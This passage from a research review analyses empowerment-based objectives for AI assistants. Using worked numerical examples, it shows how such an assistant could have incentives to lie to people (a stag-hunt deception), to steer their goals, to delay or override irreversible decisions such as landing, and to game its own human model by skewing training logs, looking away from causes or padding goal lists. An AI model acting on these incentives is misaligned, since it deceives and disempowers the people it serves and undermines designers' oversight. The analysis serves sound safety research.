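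This neutrality disappears when the assistant plans ahead. A deployed objective would add up the scores of the states the human passes through, and which states she passes through depends on what she does. Suppose she is choosing between a job that lets her pick one of eight cities to work in each year, worth 3 bits, and a job that offers only four cities, worth 2 bits. She prefers the second job, for reasons that have nothing to do with cities, and will take it with 95% probability. Her expected empowerment is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 2.05 bits a year. If the assistant talks her into the first job, so that she takes it with 95% probability, her expected empowerment rises to 2.95 bits a year. The assistant therefore gains 0.9 bits a year by changing her mind.

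### Individual power favours situations where she chooses well

Individual power penalised both ways of making the commuter indifferent, because it depends on whether she arrives on time. Where her judgement is concerned, it creates roughly the opposite incentives to effective empowerment, as it did when the library visitor learned the floor plan.

If the human model lets β vary with the situation, an assistant that maximises individual power might help the human choose better, for example by making sure she sleeps well or giving her a clear summary before a difficult decision. But it could also keep her away from places where it expects her to choose badly.

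For example, suppose she could go to a noisy family party or spend the evening at home. The party offers eight things to do, and in the model she is 7 times as likely to pick the one she wants as any one of the others. She therefore succeeds half the time, and her individual power there is log₂(8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit. Home offers only four things to do, but the ratio there is 27, so she succeeds 90% of the time and has 1.70 bits. If the ratio were 7 in both places, she would have 0.97 bits at home, and the assistant would slightly favour the party. So the assistant would keep her at home only because it expects her to think more clearly there.

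Keeping β fixed would remove this incentive, but it would also remove the assistant's reasons to let her sleep and to keep her in practice. A designer might instead let β rise with changes in the person but not with differences between places, though many cases, such as a quiet room, are hard to classify.

### False beliefs in a stag hunt

Heitzig and Potham expect that an assistant with their objective might give people false beliefs about one another when correct beliefs would make those people less able to attain goals. They suggest this could happen in coordination games but don't work out an example.

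The stag hunt is a standard coordination game. Ada and Ben both need to store enough food for the winter. If they hunt a stag together, they are certain to get enough. If one hunts the stag alone, that person gets nothing. Either can hunt hares without help, which yields enough food half the time. So each will hunt the stag only if they think the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

Suppose each of them has four possible plans for the spring, all of which require getting through the winter. They then hunt in the same way whichever plan they have, and individual power is log₂(4 × C²), where C is the chance of getting enough food. The empowerment column in the table counts only whether a person has enough food.

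| What each expects the other to hunt | Chance of enough food | Empowerment in bits | Individual power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hares | 50% | 0.32 | 0 |
| The stag | 100% | 0.32 | 2 |

Ada and Ben have hunted hares for years, and each correctly expects the other to continue. The assistant tells each of them that the other has decided to hunt the stag. This is false when the assistant says it, but both act on it, so it comes true and each gains 2 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment has no reason to tell them this or to refrain, since neither person's choice changes how much difference the other's makes.

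Few people would object strongly to this lie, since both hunters end up better off and their beliefs end up accurate. A small change to the example makes the lie worse. Suppose Ben oversleeps on six days out of ten, so a joint hunt succeeds only 40% of the time. Ben is also bad at catching hares and gets enough food alone only 10% of the time, while Ada still gets enough alone 50% of the time. If Ada knows this, she hunts alone.

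In Heitzig and Potham's full objective, with the parameter for inequality between people again set to 1, each person adds a penalty of 2^(−bits), so the person with less power counts for more.

| | Ada's chance of enough food | Ben's chance of enough food | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada knows that Ben oversleeps | 50% | 10% | 1 + 25 = 26 |
| Ada thinks Ben turns up nine days in ten | 40% | 40% | 1.56 + 1.56 ≈ 3.1 |

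The assistant lowers the total cost by deceiving Ada. She is worse off than before, and her belief never comes true. The weight on the least powerful person is meant to make the objective fairer, but it also makes the deception worthwhile. If Ada knew the facts, she might choose to help Ben anyway, but in the model she pursues only her own goals.

### Commitments can make true beliefs useful

An assistant can also raise people's power by making their beliefs accurate. Heitzig and Potham consider a single, perfectly rational person who doesn't know what the assistant will do and treats any action the assistant hasn't ruled out as possible. They prove that an assistant that always takes the highest-scoring action then does at least as well, and usually better, if it makes a binding commitment (a promise it can't break) to do what it would have done anyway.

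Suppose the assistant will bring a car to the north gate of a park, and the person must choose a gate now. If she doesn't know which gate the assistant will choose, she picks the wrong one half the time and misses the car. With four possible errands, all requiring the car, she has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. If the assistant commits to the north gate, she has 2 bits. Ada and Ben got the same gain from the first lie, but here it comes from the assistant giving up the option of surprising her. An assistant that maximises empowerment has no such reason to commit, because the capacity formula has no term for beliefs.

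Commitments could also help in the original stag hunt, where Ben is punctual. The assistant could promise anyone who turns up alone for the stag a 60% chance of getting enough food from the assistant's stores. Hunting the stag is then better than hunting hares, whatever the other person does. If Ada and Ben both know about the promise, both turn up, and the assistant never has to give out the food. They have 2 bits each, and neither believes anything false.

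The theorem doesn't guarantee that the assistant will choose this solution, because it covers only one person and doesn't compare promises with lies. In the stag hunt, the promise and the lie produce the same individual power, so a small difference in the resources they require could determine which one the assistant chooses, and the lie doesn't require a food store. The assistant must also be able to explain its commitment. Heitzig and Potham note that describing a complicated policy in full will usually be impossible. They sketch an arrangement in which the assistant labels a limited number of buttons, each committing it to one way of behaving, and chooses the set that best covers the person's possible goals.

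To discourage lies, they suggest penalising the divergence between what people believe about others and what the human model predicts. This penalty would also give the assistant a reason to tell people what it expects others to do. But it has two gaps when applied to the hunters.

The penalty is zero for the first lie, because once Ada and Ben have both heard that the other will hunt the stag, the model predicts that both will, and their beliefs match the prediction. The penalty applies to Ada's belief that Ben turns up nine days in ten, when the model's prediction is four in ten. On the usual definitions, the divergence is at most 1.1 bits. But the lie behind this belief lowers the cost by about 23, so the designer would have to weight the penalty at more than 20 units of cost per bit to prevent it. Heitzig and Potham don't propose a weight.

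The penalty compares people's beliefs with the human model rather than the facts, so it also gives an assistant with a wrong model a reason to talk people out of correct beliefs. To apply the penalty, the assistant has to find out what people believe.

### Shifting what the person wants

The basic form of individual power counts all goals equally, so it gives the assistant no direct reason to change a person's goals. If the designer instead weights the goals by how likely the person is to have them, as in some of the repairs for useless options, the assistant does have a direct reason to change the person's goals.

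Suppose someone is deciding whether to take up the ukulele or the cello. With the assistant's help, she would learn to play the ukulele well with a probability of 0.9 and the cello with a probability of 0.3. If she is equally likely to want either, her average chance of success is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

Now the assistant praises the ukulele at every opportunity, until the odds are 90 to 10:

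0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

The average has risen by 0.24, although her chance of learning either instrument hasn't changed. To get the same increase honestly, the assistant would have to raise her chance of learning the cello from 0.3 to 0.78. The weighted version of individual power also rises, from −1.15 to −0.44 bits with ζ = 2.

The shift also gives the assistant less reason to help with the harder goal, for example by finding her a better cello teacher. At even odds, each percentage point the assistant adds to her chance with the cello raises the average by half a point. At 90 to 10, each point raises the average by only a tenth of a point. If she gets less help with the cello, the ukulele looks even more sensible.

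*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* raises this problem for its own proposal, which averages over the goals people might come to have. An assistant that influences which goals people choose can steer them toward ones that are easier to satisfy. It could also distort its own estimate of what a person wants without influencing the person, which calls for different safeguards. The paper suggests limiting how fast the weights on the goals may change, for example to a certain number of bits per year.

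Such a limit is looser than it sounds, because several small moves use up less of it than one large move. Suppose the limit is 0.1 bits a year, measured by the relative entropy of the new weights to the old. Moving from 50/50 to 90/10 in one jump takes 0.53 bits, which is more than five years' allowance. With smaller moves, the weights can reach about 68/32 after the first year, 85/15 after the second, and 90/10 early in the third.

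The limit also treats honest changes of mind the same as manipulated ones. If she hears a recital, falls in love with the cello and never thinks of the ukulele again, the assistant will still put a weight of 32% on the ukulele a year later. An assistant that plans far ahead also still gains by shifting her goals, but the gain comes later.

A more direct approach would be to set the weights by what she would have wanted if the assistant had never existed. The paper discusses this idea but says it is doubtful that anyone could find that out. It also suggests defining what distinguishes goals from other parts of the world, so that designers could forbid the assistant from influencing goals. It proposes studying this in something like the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, where players can change the goal just as they change other parts of the world.

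Freezing the weights at their values from before the assistant arrived would remove the incentive, since the ukulele would keep its 50% weight however much the assistant praised it. But the weights would become out of date. If the assistant keeps updating them instead, faster updates make it more responsive to the person's goals but also let it gain more by changing those goals.

### Preventing decisions that close off options

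People often use their power in ways that leave them with less of it. For example, they spend their savings, sign contracts and settle in one town. An objective that rewards the assistant when people have options can therefore give it a reason to stop them.

Du and colleagues saw a version of this in their moon-lander game. When they set the weight of the empowerment bonus too high, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a craft can go to more places from the air than from the ground. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that a family with a child has fewer choices about where to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that prevents people from having children.

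The game may have been too short to give the copilot a reason to land. In a real mission, the craft would run out of fuel and crash, whereas a crew that landed safely would have plenty to do. Suppose the crew has 3 bits of empowerment per step in the air and 2 bits per step on the ground, and the fuel lasts for another ten steps. If the copilot looks no more than ten steps ahead, it never lands. If it looks further ahead, it hovers until the fuel is almost gone and then lands, because that gives the highest total. So the longer horizon prevents the crash, but the copilot still doesn't land when the pilot wants to. A longer horizon also doesn't help when nothing forces a decision. A couple can postpone having a child for years, and an assistant that looks further ahead counts more years in which a child would restrict their holidays.

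Measuring attainment seems to offer a better answer. If the copilot never lets the pilot land, she can't attain the goal of landing at any particular site, so her individual power is low even while she is in the air. Heitzig and Potham argue on these grounds that their assistant may delay carrying out an irreversible order and ask whether the human is sure, but will eventually obey.

Their example has a person who wants either A or B and makes a mistake in 10% of her choices. She gives an order, and the assistant then asks her to confirm it a set number of times. If she confirms every time, it obeys. If she fails to confirm once, she starts again. Each order or confirmation takes one step, and her discount is 0.99. The assistant gets it wrong only if she gives the wrong order by mistake and then mistakenly confirms it every time. If k is the number of steps in a round, including the order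 itself, her capability for each goal is

C = γᵏ × 0.9ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ × (1 − 0.9ᵏ − 0.1ᵏ))

The numerator is the discounted chance that the first round ends with the right result, and the denominator accounts for rounds she has to repeat.

| Requests for confirmation | Chance of the wrong result | Capability | Individual power in bits (ζ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.964 | 0.89 |
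| 2 | 0.14% | 0.958 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.941 | 0.82 |

The assistant does best by asking for confirmation once. Asking again would prevent a few more mistakes, but the delay would outweigh that benefit. With a discount factor of 0.999, delay matters less and the assistant would ask twice. This behaviour seems sensible, and it follows from the formula without any special rule about confirmation. According to Heitzig and Potham, an assistant that maximises empowerment would have no reason to ask, because the empowerment formula doesn't account for mistakes.

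The example gives weaker support than it seems to for the claim that the assistant will eventually obey. It assumes that the assistant commits in advance to obeying after the set number of confirmations. It also assumes that the assistant is perfectly impatient, so it cares only about the human's power just before she chooses and not about what she can do afterwards.

Without these two assumptions, the copilot can keep putting off the landing. Suppose there are nine goals: being at each of eight landing sites, and being in the air. In the air, the pilot has log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits, ignoring the discount, as long as the copilot will obey her. After landing she has 0 bits, because nothing else happens in this small world. When she orders a landing, the copilot can obey, or it can preserve her 3.17 bits for one more step by waiting. It then faces the same choice. A copilot that takes the future into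 account and always picks the highest-scoring action therefore never lands. But if it never lands, the pilot never had 3.17 bits, because that figure assumed the copilot would obey her.

A binding commitment solves this, since the copilot can't go back on it when the order comes. In a richer world, landing would also open up new options, so the copilot would have less reason to delay. But many decisions leave people with fewer options, and a designer should not expect the attainment measure alone to make the copilot obey those decisions.

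A commitment to obey an order also doesn't stop the assistant from influencing whether anyone gives it. For example, an assistant that has committed to helping a couple once they decide to have a child can still spend the year before that decision telling them what childcare costs, which may discourage them.

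## Keeping the assistant from shaping its own model of the human

An assistant can raise its empowerment score without changing a person's abilities or surroundings. It calculates the score from its model of her, so the score goes up whenever the model rates her as more capable, even if she isn't.

Heitzig and Potham warn at the end of their paper that faults in training the world model, in its level of detail or in the choice of goals could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so to "wishful thinking". They are particularly worried about the human model, and they call for independent researchers to try to break the whole approach.

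### Honest errors, lucky errors and arranged errors

The assistant's model of a person may be wrong about how well she finds her way. Even if the error is unintended and as likely to be too low as too high, it can hurt her, as the overlong menu did.

An assistant that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that plan, even if its errors average zero. Suppose it has 50 plans for familiar situations, each truly worth 3 bits to her, and its estimates are typically off by 0.1 bits. It has another 50 plans for unfamiliar situations, each truly worth 2 bits, and its estimates of these are typically off by 1 bit. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the highest estimate is on average about 3.2 bits among the familiar plans and about 4.2 among the unfamiliar ones. The assistant therefore usually picks an unfamiliar plan, and she gets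 2 bits instead of 3. Picking the highest estimate tends to favour the situations in which the assistant understands her least, because its errors are largest there.

The formula for individual power adds a bias even without a search. Suppose the human could attain each of 100 goals with a probability of 0.1. With ζ = 2, her score is log₂(100 × 0.1²) = 0 bits. Now suppose the model's estimates are 0 for half of these goals and 0.2 for the other half. The estimates are right on average, but the score becomes log₂(50 × 0.2²) = 1 bit. In this example, random errors add ζ − 1 bits, so they would add 3 bits at ζ = 4. The exponent is meant to favour reliable options, but a noisy model makes some options look more reliable than they are.

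The assistant can also introduce errors into its model of the human by influencing the training data. Suppose a person often chooses among eight options, picking the one she wants 90% of the time on easy days and 30% on hard days, for an overall rate of 60%. If the assistant makes the choice itself on hard days, the log of her own choices contains only easy days. A model trained on that log estimates her success rate at 90%, which raises her calculated individual power from 1.53 to 2.70 bits, even though she is no better at choosing and no longer chooses on hard days.

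Whether the assistant gains from this depends on which version of the model scores its plans. If it scores every plan with its current model, that model predicts she will succeed 60% of the time whatever the log later contains, so distorting the log gains the assistant nothing. But if the assistant learns by trial and error from the scores of a constantly retrained model, its scores rise after it has been stepping in on hard days. Training then reinforces the habit, even if no one, including the assistant, intends it.

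*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains its assistant by trial and error. The method repeatedly collects experience with the current assistant, retrains the estimator that supplies the score, and updates the assistant with that score. Heitzig and Potham's assistant plans with a given model, but they note that its actions affect the observations its models are based on, and that its behaviour will influence its own effective reward.

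### Looking away

Myers and colleagues' method assumes that the person and the assistant have the same description of the state. They also warn that designers must take care when an assistant can restrict the information in its own observations, because this could lead to reward hacking (raising the reward in ways the designers didn't want).

They don't give an example, but the formula for effective empowerment makes it easy to construct one. A pedestrian always crosses when the light is green and always waits when it is red, and each colour shows half the time. The score for one moment is

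I(A; S′ | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, S′)

When the assistant's camera shows the light, the assistant can always predict her action, so both terms are zero and so is the score. If the assistant points the camera away from the light, her two possible actions look equally likely, and the assistant can tell which one she took from where she stands afterwards. This raises the score to 1 bit, although the street and the pedestrian haven't changed.

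The assistant gains by hiding the causes of her behaviour while still observing the effects. Hiding the outcome would not work, because a less precise view of the later state can only lower the mutual information.

Measuring individual power can give the assistant another reason to avoid evidence about the user. Suppose the designer sets the model of the human to treat a new user as competent until the evidence shows otherwise. An assistant that learns from the updated score then does better if it avoids evidence of incompetence. The designer could make the model assume the worst about anything the assistant hasn't observed, but the assistant would then have a reason to watch the user as closely as possible. Using sensors that the assistant can't move or switch off avoids both problems, though it gives up some useful flexibility.

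### A goal listed sixteen times

The list of goals is also part of the model. Suppose it contains "seeing her sister" once and "having tea" in 16 variants, one for each mug in the cupboard. If we ignore the goals she has already attained, for simplicity, an assistant that makes sure she can see her sister scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits, while one that makes sure she can have tea in whichever mug she likes scores log₂ 16 = 4 bits. With ζ = 2, even a 26% chance of tea in each mug scores higher than the certainty of seeing her sister, because 16 × 0.26² is more than 1.

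Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that uneven lists leave room for manipulation as well as mistakes. If the assistant can extend the list from conversations with her, it could ask which mug she would like. This lengthens the list with items the assistant can easily deliver but, unlike praising the ukulele, doesn't change what she wants.

Goals that are much broader than others can also weaken the assistant's incentive to help. Suppose someone adds 1,000 goals that the human meets wherever she goes, such as being on Earth. Her score is then at least 9.97 bits, and being able to see her sister adds only 0.0014 bits, so the assistant has almost no reason to help her do that.

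Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. This would require statistical data about human goals but no data about a particular person's goals, and it would largely prevent the assistant from influencing the list. But people write about some goals in far more variations than others, so the list could still be uneven.

Their other proposal is to have no separate list. Every possible state becomes a goal, and in a world where only one route leads to each state, the score follows from a single formula:

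2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ × Σ P(s′)^ζ × 2^I(s′), summed over all possible next states s′

Here I is individual power, and P(s′) is the probability that she gets to s′ next if she tries to. The 1 stands for the state she is already in. In worlds where several routes can lead to the same state, the formula is the same, but each goal is a path, meaning a particular sequence of states from now on.

This removes the freedom to write a convenient list, but the result now depends on how the designer describes states. If the description records which mug she is holding, there are 16 tea states again.

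The board of toggles shows how much this matters. With seven working toggles and the rooms blocked, there are 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 paths of up to three steps. With the rooms open and the toggles frozen, there are 28. For someone who never makes a mistake, and without discounting, the scores are 9.19 and 4.81 bits, so the assistant blocks the rooms. If the description leaves out the board, blocking the rooms leaves only waiting, which gives four paths, or 2 bits, so the assistant opens the rooms. The repair therefore works only if someone other than the assistant sets the description of states, and does it well.

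Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also say that a robot maximising individual power can game the choice of its goal family. They leave the analysis and an architectural fix to a companion manuscript.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A model of a person can also become wrong because the assistant acts on it. Suppose an assistant estimates the probability p that a learner driver can complete a trip without help, and lets her drive more often when the estimate is higher. Practice makes her better, so her real chance depends on the estimate:

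real chance = 0.3 + 0.5 × p

If the estimate is 0.4, she gets enough practice to reach 0.5, so using the estimate makes it too low. Only an estimate of 0.6 comes true. Predictions that influence their own outcome are called performative.

If people react strongly enough to a prediction, several different predictions can each come true. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. A forecast of 0.1 would discourage everyone and come true, but a forecast of 0.9 would also come true. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to steer outcomes by choosing between self-fulfilling answers. He accepts that forecasts influence people, since people ask for them in order to act on them.

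An assistant whose score depends on its model of the human would have a reason to choose which self-fulfilling predictions to make, because some give more bits than others. The choice may suit the person, as when the assistant trusts a learner and she improves, but the formula rewards the assistant only for the number of bits.

Heitzig and Potham suggest dealing with performative predictions by asking the model counterfactual questions. The simplest such question is how likely an event would be if nobody ever saw or used the answer. The model can't pick a convenient self-fulfilling answer, because the question is about a world in which the answer has no effect.

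For this idea they cite Heitzig's paper and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). But Heitzig attributes counterfactual questions to two other papers, Bengio and colleagues (2024) and Fornasiere and colleagues (2026). He says the Bengio and Richardson paper instead uses questions about what will happen once someone *has* read the answer, and he takes the same approach.

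He objects to counterfactual questions because their premise becomes false as soon as anyone reads the answer. Suppose that without an estimate, the assistant would give the learner a standard amount of practice, and her chance would be 0.4. The correct counterfactual answer is then 0.4, but once the assistant acts on that answer, her real chance is 0.5.

Heitzig proposes that the system report a set of values, chosen by a rule that the designer fixes in advance. The system reports the smallest set that contains exactly the values that would result if people adopted any part of it and acted on that part. He shows that for a single probability, under a mild assumption about how people react, this set is an interval. It runs from the value without any answer to the value that someone would reach by asking repeatedly and acting on each answer. For the learner, those answers are 0.4, 0.5, 0.55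 and so on towards 0.6, so the interval is 0.4 to 0.6.

If she has eight possible destinations, her individual power is between 0.36 and 1.53 bits. An assistant that ranks plans still needs one number, so the designer also has to fix a rule for choosing it, such as always using the lower end. The smallest set can also miss self-fulfilling values far from the starting point, such as the founder's 0.9 if her prospects without a forecast are poor. Heitzig describes a variant that includes all self-fulfilling values, but it can give a much wider interval.

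Feedback also makes a model harder to check. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) considers methods that report a set of possible outcomes and guarantee that it contains the real outcome with a chosen probability, even after people have reacted to the predictions. A number L measures how strongly the predictions affect the outcomes. The paper proves that if L is 1 or more, no method can give this guarantee in every such environment without sometimes reporting a useless set. If L is less than 1, the number of observations needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − L)². If the learner's 0.5 is the right value for L, the designer needs about four times as much data as without feedback. At 0.9, the designer would need about a hundred times as much.

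### Who trains the human model

Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset, so that the effects of using its predictions never influence its training. The predictor may still forecast those effects, but training doesn't reward it for bringing them about.

The dataset also has to separate facts from what people say. If an assistant tells a woman that she is a bad driver and she repeats it, the data should record that she *said* so and leave open whether it is true. The paper gives requirements for this step but no finished method.

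A human model trained in this way would remove the incentive to arrange errors, but some errors could still favour the assistant by chance. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It concerns kinds of harm that would require many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare. However, a maximiser that searches thousands of plans needs only one error that happens to favour one of them.

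The designer's main options compare as follows.

| Who trains the human model, and on what | Errors that remain | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant, on everything it records | Honest, lucky and arranged | Small at first, because the model follows her changes |
| A separate team, on the assistant's logs | Honest, lucky and some arranged | Small at first, but the assistant still affects what the logs contain |
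| A separate team, once, and then frozen | Honest and lucky | Grows as she changes |
| A separate team, on randomly chosen occasions when the assistant follows a fixed routine | Honest and lucky | Large at first, because data arrive slowly |

Freezing the model can do harm, because the assistant then misses changes in the person's abilities. Suppose a person who picks correctly among eight options half the time learns to do so 90% of the time. Her individual power rises from 1 bit to 2.70 bits, but the frozen model still puts it at 1 bit, so the assistant will go on treating her as a beginner. A model frozen when she was already an expert would likewise miss a later decline.

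Learning from random occasions avoids this but is slow. Suppose she makes 20 choices a day and the assistant follows its fixed routine for one of them, picked at random. To estimate a success rate near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the team needs about 385 observations, which takes more than a year. For a margin of 10 points, it needs about 96, which takes about three months. Pooling data from many users would be faster but would tell the team less about her.

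Whichever option the designer chooses, someone should test the model on behaviour that it hasn't learned from. An ordinary test can be misleading. Suppose the model is right in 99 situations out of 100, where the human has 3 bits of empowerment, but overestimates her empowerment in the remaining one, giving 5 bits when she has 1. If the test covers all the situations equally, the average error is only 0.04 bits, and the model passes. The assistant then steers her into the one bad situation whenever it can, and the error there is 4 bits. So the team has to repeat the test on behaviour recorded after the assistant has started to optimise, and should choose the test cases without the assistant's help.

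The test also has to cover goals she doesn't currently have. The team could ask volunteers to pursue assigned goals and compare their success with the model's predictions, although people may try less hard for a goal someone else chose.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues guarantee a minimum for how much a successful person reveals about her goal, but only for the modelled human, so the guarantee's usefulness also depends on the model's accuracy. They suggest that a known limit on the model's error would extend the guarantee to the real person. Suppose the model's probability for any set of actions is never wrong by more than 2 percentage points at any step. Over ten steps, the predicted chance of success can then be wrong by at most 20 points. If the model predicts 90% for each of two goals, the real figure is at least 70%, and the guaranteed minimum falls from 0.53 bits to 0.12. If the error can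 reach 5 points per step, no guarantee is left.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose tracking how often people reach the goal they are pursuing and how many of the listed goals are met on average, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. The second figure helps separate success from chance. They advise against using the result as a training signal, because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement.

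### Does the human model contain most of the alignment problem?

All of these precautions assume that a good enough model of the human is possible. Participants in an online forum discussion about AI that would empower humanity disagreed about how much such a model would have to contain.

One side pointed to fences at the top of stairs, limits on the sale of dangerous drugs, and electrical sockets that cover live wires. These all remove options, and they protect people only because people make mistakes. Under a formula that assumes a perfectly rational user, the fence would be a pure loss. The designer therefore has to specify that the AI should empower people who have human-level rationality. This side argued that modelling human irrationality is an ill-posed problem that contains most of the difficulty of alignment.

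The other side replied that the AI doesn't need to model irrationality and that doing so is usually a mistake. Death, disability and addiction take away far more options than a fence does, so an AI that considers long-term empowerment will put up the fence anyway. A child may not understand what the fence is for, but the AI should calculate the child's empowerment with its own, better model of the world, which predicts the accident.

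Suppose a child upstairs has five options: go into any of four rooms, or jump down the stairs, which a fence would block. Empowerment is 2.32 bits without the fence and 2 bits with it. If a fall leaves the child with 0 bits, the fence gives more bits on average once the chance of a fall exceeds 14%. If the AI is risk-averse and minimizes the average of 2^(−bits) instead, the threshold is about 6%. In either case, the AI has to know how likely the child is to fall.

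The second side is right that this doesn't require a theory of irrationality, since accident statistics would be enough. But a prediction of how often children fall is still a model of human error, and the empowerment formula doesn't include one because it assumes the user never makes mistakes.

Calculating individual power requires more than accident statistics, because the human model has to predict what people would do to pursue each goal. Someone who presses the button for coffee may want coffee, or she may want tea and have pressed the wrong button. We can't tell which from her log alone. For a lobby with four doors, a designer could learn how people pursue each goal by giving them errands and watching them, so the first side's claim seems too strong in that case.

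The argument is more convincing for an assistant that is active in every part of someone's life. The richer human model that Heitzig and Potham sketch includes the person's habits, how often she follows them, and what she expects of other people. They describe these as the only parts of their world model that depend significantly on meaning, and note that systems based on language models already understand social norms. But a designer would have to predict how she would pursue goals she has never had, in situations nobody has recorded, and tests with errands can cover only a few of those situations.

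## Measuring a trained assistant: tests and experimental results

The incentives described so far follow from formulas and small examples. Whether a trained assistant acts on them also depends on what its environment allows and how well the training worked. An experiment can reveal gaming only if it measures something besides the score, and the experiments with empowerment-trained assistants differ considerably in what else they measured.

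### Trapped walkers and moon landers

Du and colleagues ran their grid-world trials in 2020 with a simulated person who walks greedily towards a goal. Heavy blocks trap her in either a corner or the centre. The assistant sees her and the blocks but not the goal, and it can slide a block into any adjacent free space. Each row of the table covers 100 trials with random goals for each starting position. A trial fails if she hasn't arrived after 1,000 steps, and the step counts exclude failed trials.

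| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers it from all squares | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Counts reachable states | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
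| Uses the variance of end states | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

The assistant that counted states never failed, but when the person started from the centre, she needed more than twice as many steps as with an assistant that knew her goal. The variance score, which takes less compute, occasionally led the assistant to block the goal, which explains the 99%.

Because Du and colleagues recorded arrivals separately from the score, the trials could have exposed an assistant that raised the count without helping. They could not have exposed much else. Nothing in the grid happens by chance, and the simulated person walks the same way whatever the assistant does. (The count covers where the blocks end up as well as where she does, although she can't move them. So the score could have credited her with arrangements that only the assistant can make.)

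The moon-lander trials are more informative because they involved people. The copilot earned reward for landing between two flags, but it couldn't see the flags and had to rely on the pilot's last 20 inputs. One version, the empowerment copilot, also received the variance bonus. Twenty people played 50 games with each version, in balanced order and without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the plain copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot (p < 0.0001).

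The same comparison with simulated pilots gave mixed results. A pilot who pressed the wrong control 30% of the time landed in 11.6% of games alone, 8.5% with the plain copilot and 30.7% with the bonus. For a pilot with slow reactions, the bonus made no real difference (38.4% without it and 37.3% with it).

In the survey, participants agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated their own control higher, at 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. Comments suggested that the extra stability came with less control over the side thrusters. So a copilot with a bonus for human control seems to have taken some control away, though most participants could still work with it.

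These trials also produced the clearest case of gaming by a trained assistant, the copilot that hovered when the bonus had too much weight. Du and colleagues avoided this by testing weights from 0.00001 to 10 with the simulated pilots and keeping the best-performing one, 0.001. The copilot's success therefore depended partly on counting successful landings, which a designer can't do when nobody knows what the person wants.

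### A learned score in a simulated kitchen

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the grid-world test in 2024 with up to ten blocks. Its assistant maximised effective empowerment, estimated from recorded interaction. With two blocks, the assistant learned more slowly than the method of Du and colleagues but eventually performed about as well. With more blocks, it earned significantly more reward, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

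The paper's next experiment used *Overcooked*, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. A policy trained by imitation took the human's role, and the assistant passed ingredients and dishes around. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Older method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
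| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In the Cramped Room, the human earned 5.1 points with the older method's assistant and 69.3 with one that moved randomly, so the older method's assistant was getting in the way. The paper doesn't report that assistant's score on the objective it was trained to maximize, so we can't tell whether it raised that score at the human's expense (gaming) or failed to raise it (poor training).

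In one episode in the Coordination Ring, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another. It ignored a second pot that was nearly full. The paper describes this as following the human's lead. A designer should also expect this behavior from an assistant scored on the human's influence, since filling the other pot would probably have produced a meal sooner, but the human would have contributed less to it.

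Effective empowerment can reward indecision, but this experiment could have revealed that only indirectly. The imitation policy did not change during the experiment, so the assistant could not have made it more hesitant in a given situation, only steered it into situations where it hesitates. The higher rewards suggest that such steering was not the assistant's main effect. Myers and colleagues don't report how varied the human's actions were, and they acknowledge that real people may behave differently from simulated ones.

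### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) moved from games to programming in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant is a language model that suggests how to continue a program, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. The idea is that someone typing predictable code has little influence on the future, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make.

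To find that point, they took a finished program, cut it at a random place and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. Suppose the model gives the next three tokens (words or parts of words) probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The probability of the whole continuation is then 0.95 after one token, 0.86 after two and 0.26 after three. With a threshold of 0.8, the training example ends after the second token. The assistant learns to reproduce many such examples.

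The language model's likelihood thus serves as the human model. It relates to effective empowerment because the score for one action can't exceed that action's entropy, and the negative logarithm of the likelihood is a rough estimate of this entropy from a single sample. In a file that keeps every token, the later text shows exactly what the programmer typed, so the score equals the entropy. An unpredictable variable name therefore counts as much as an equally unpredictable choice of algorithm. Treating them alike does little harm here, because the assistant merely stops a little early.

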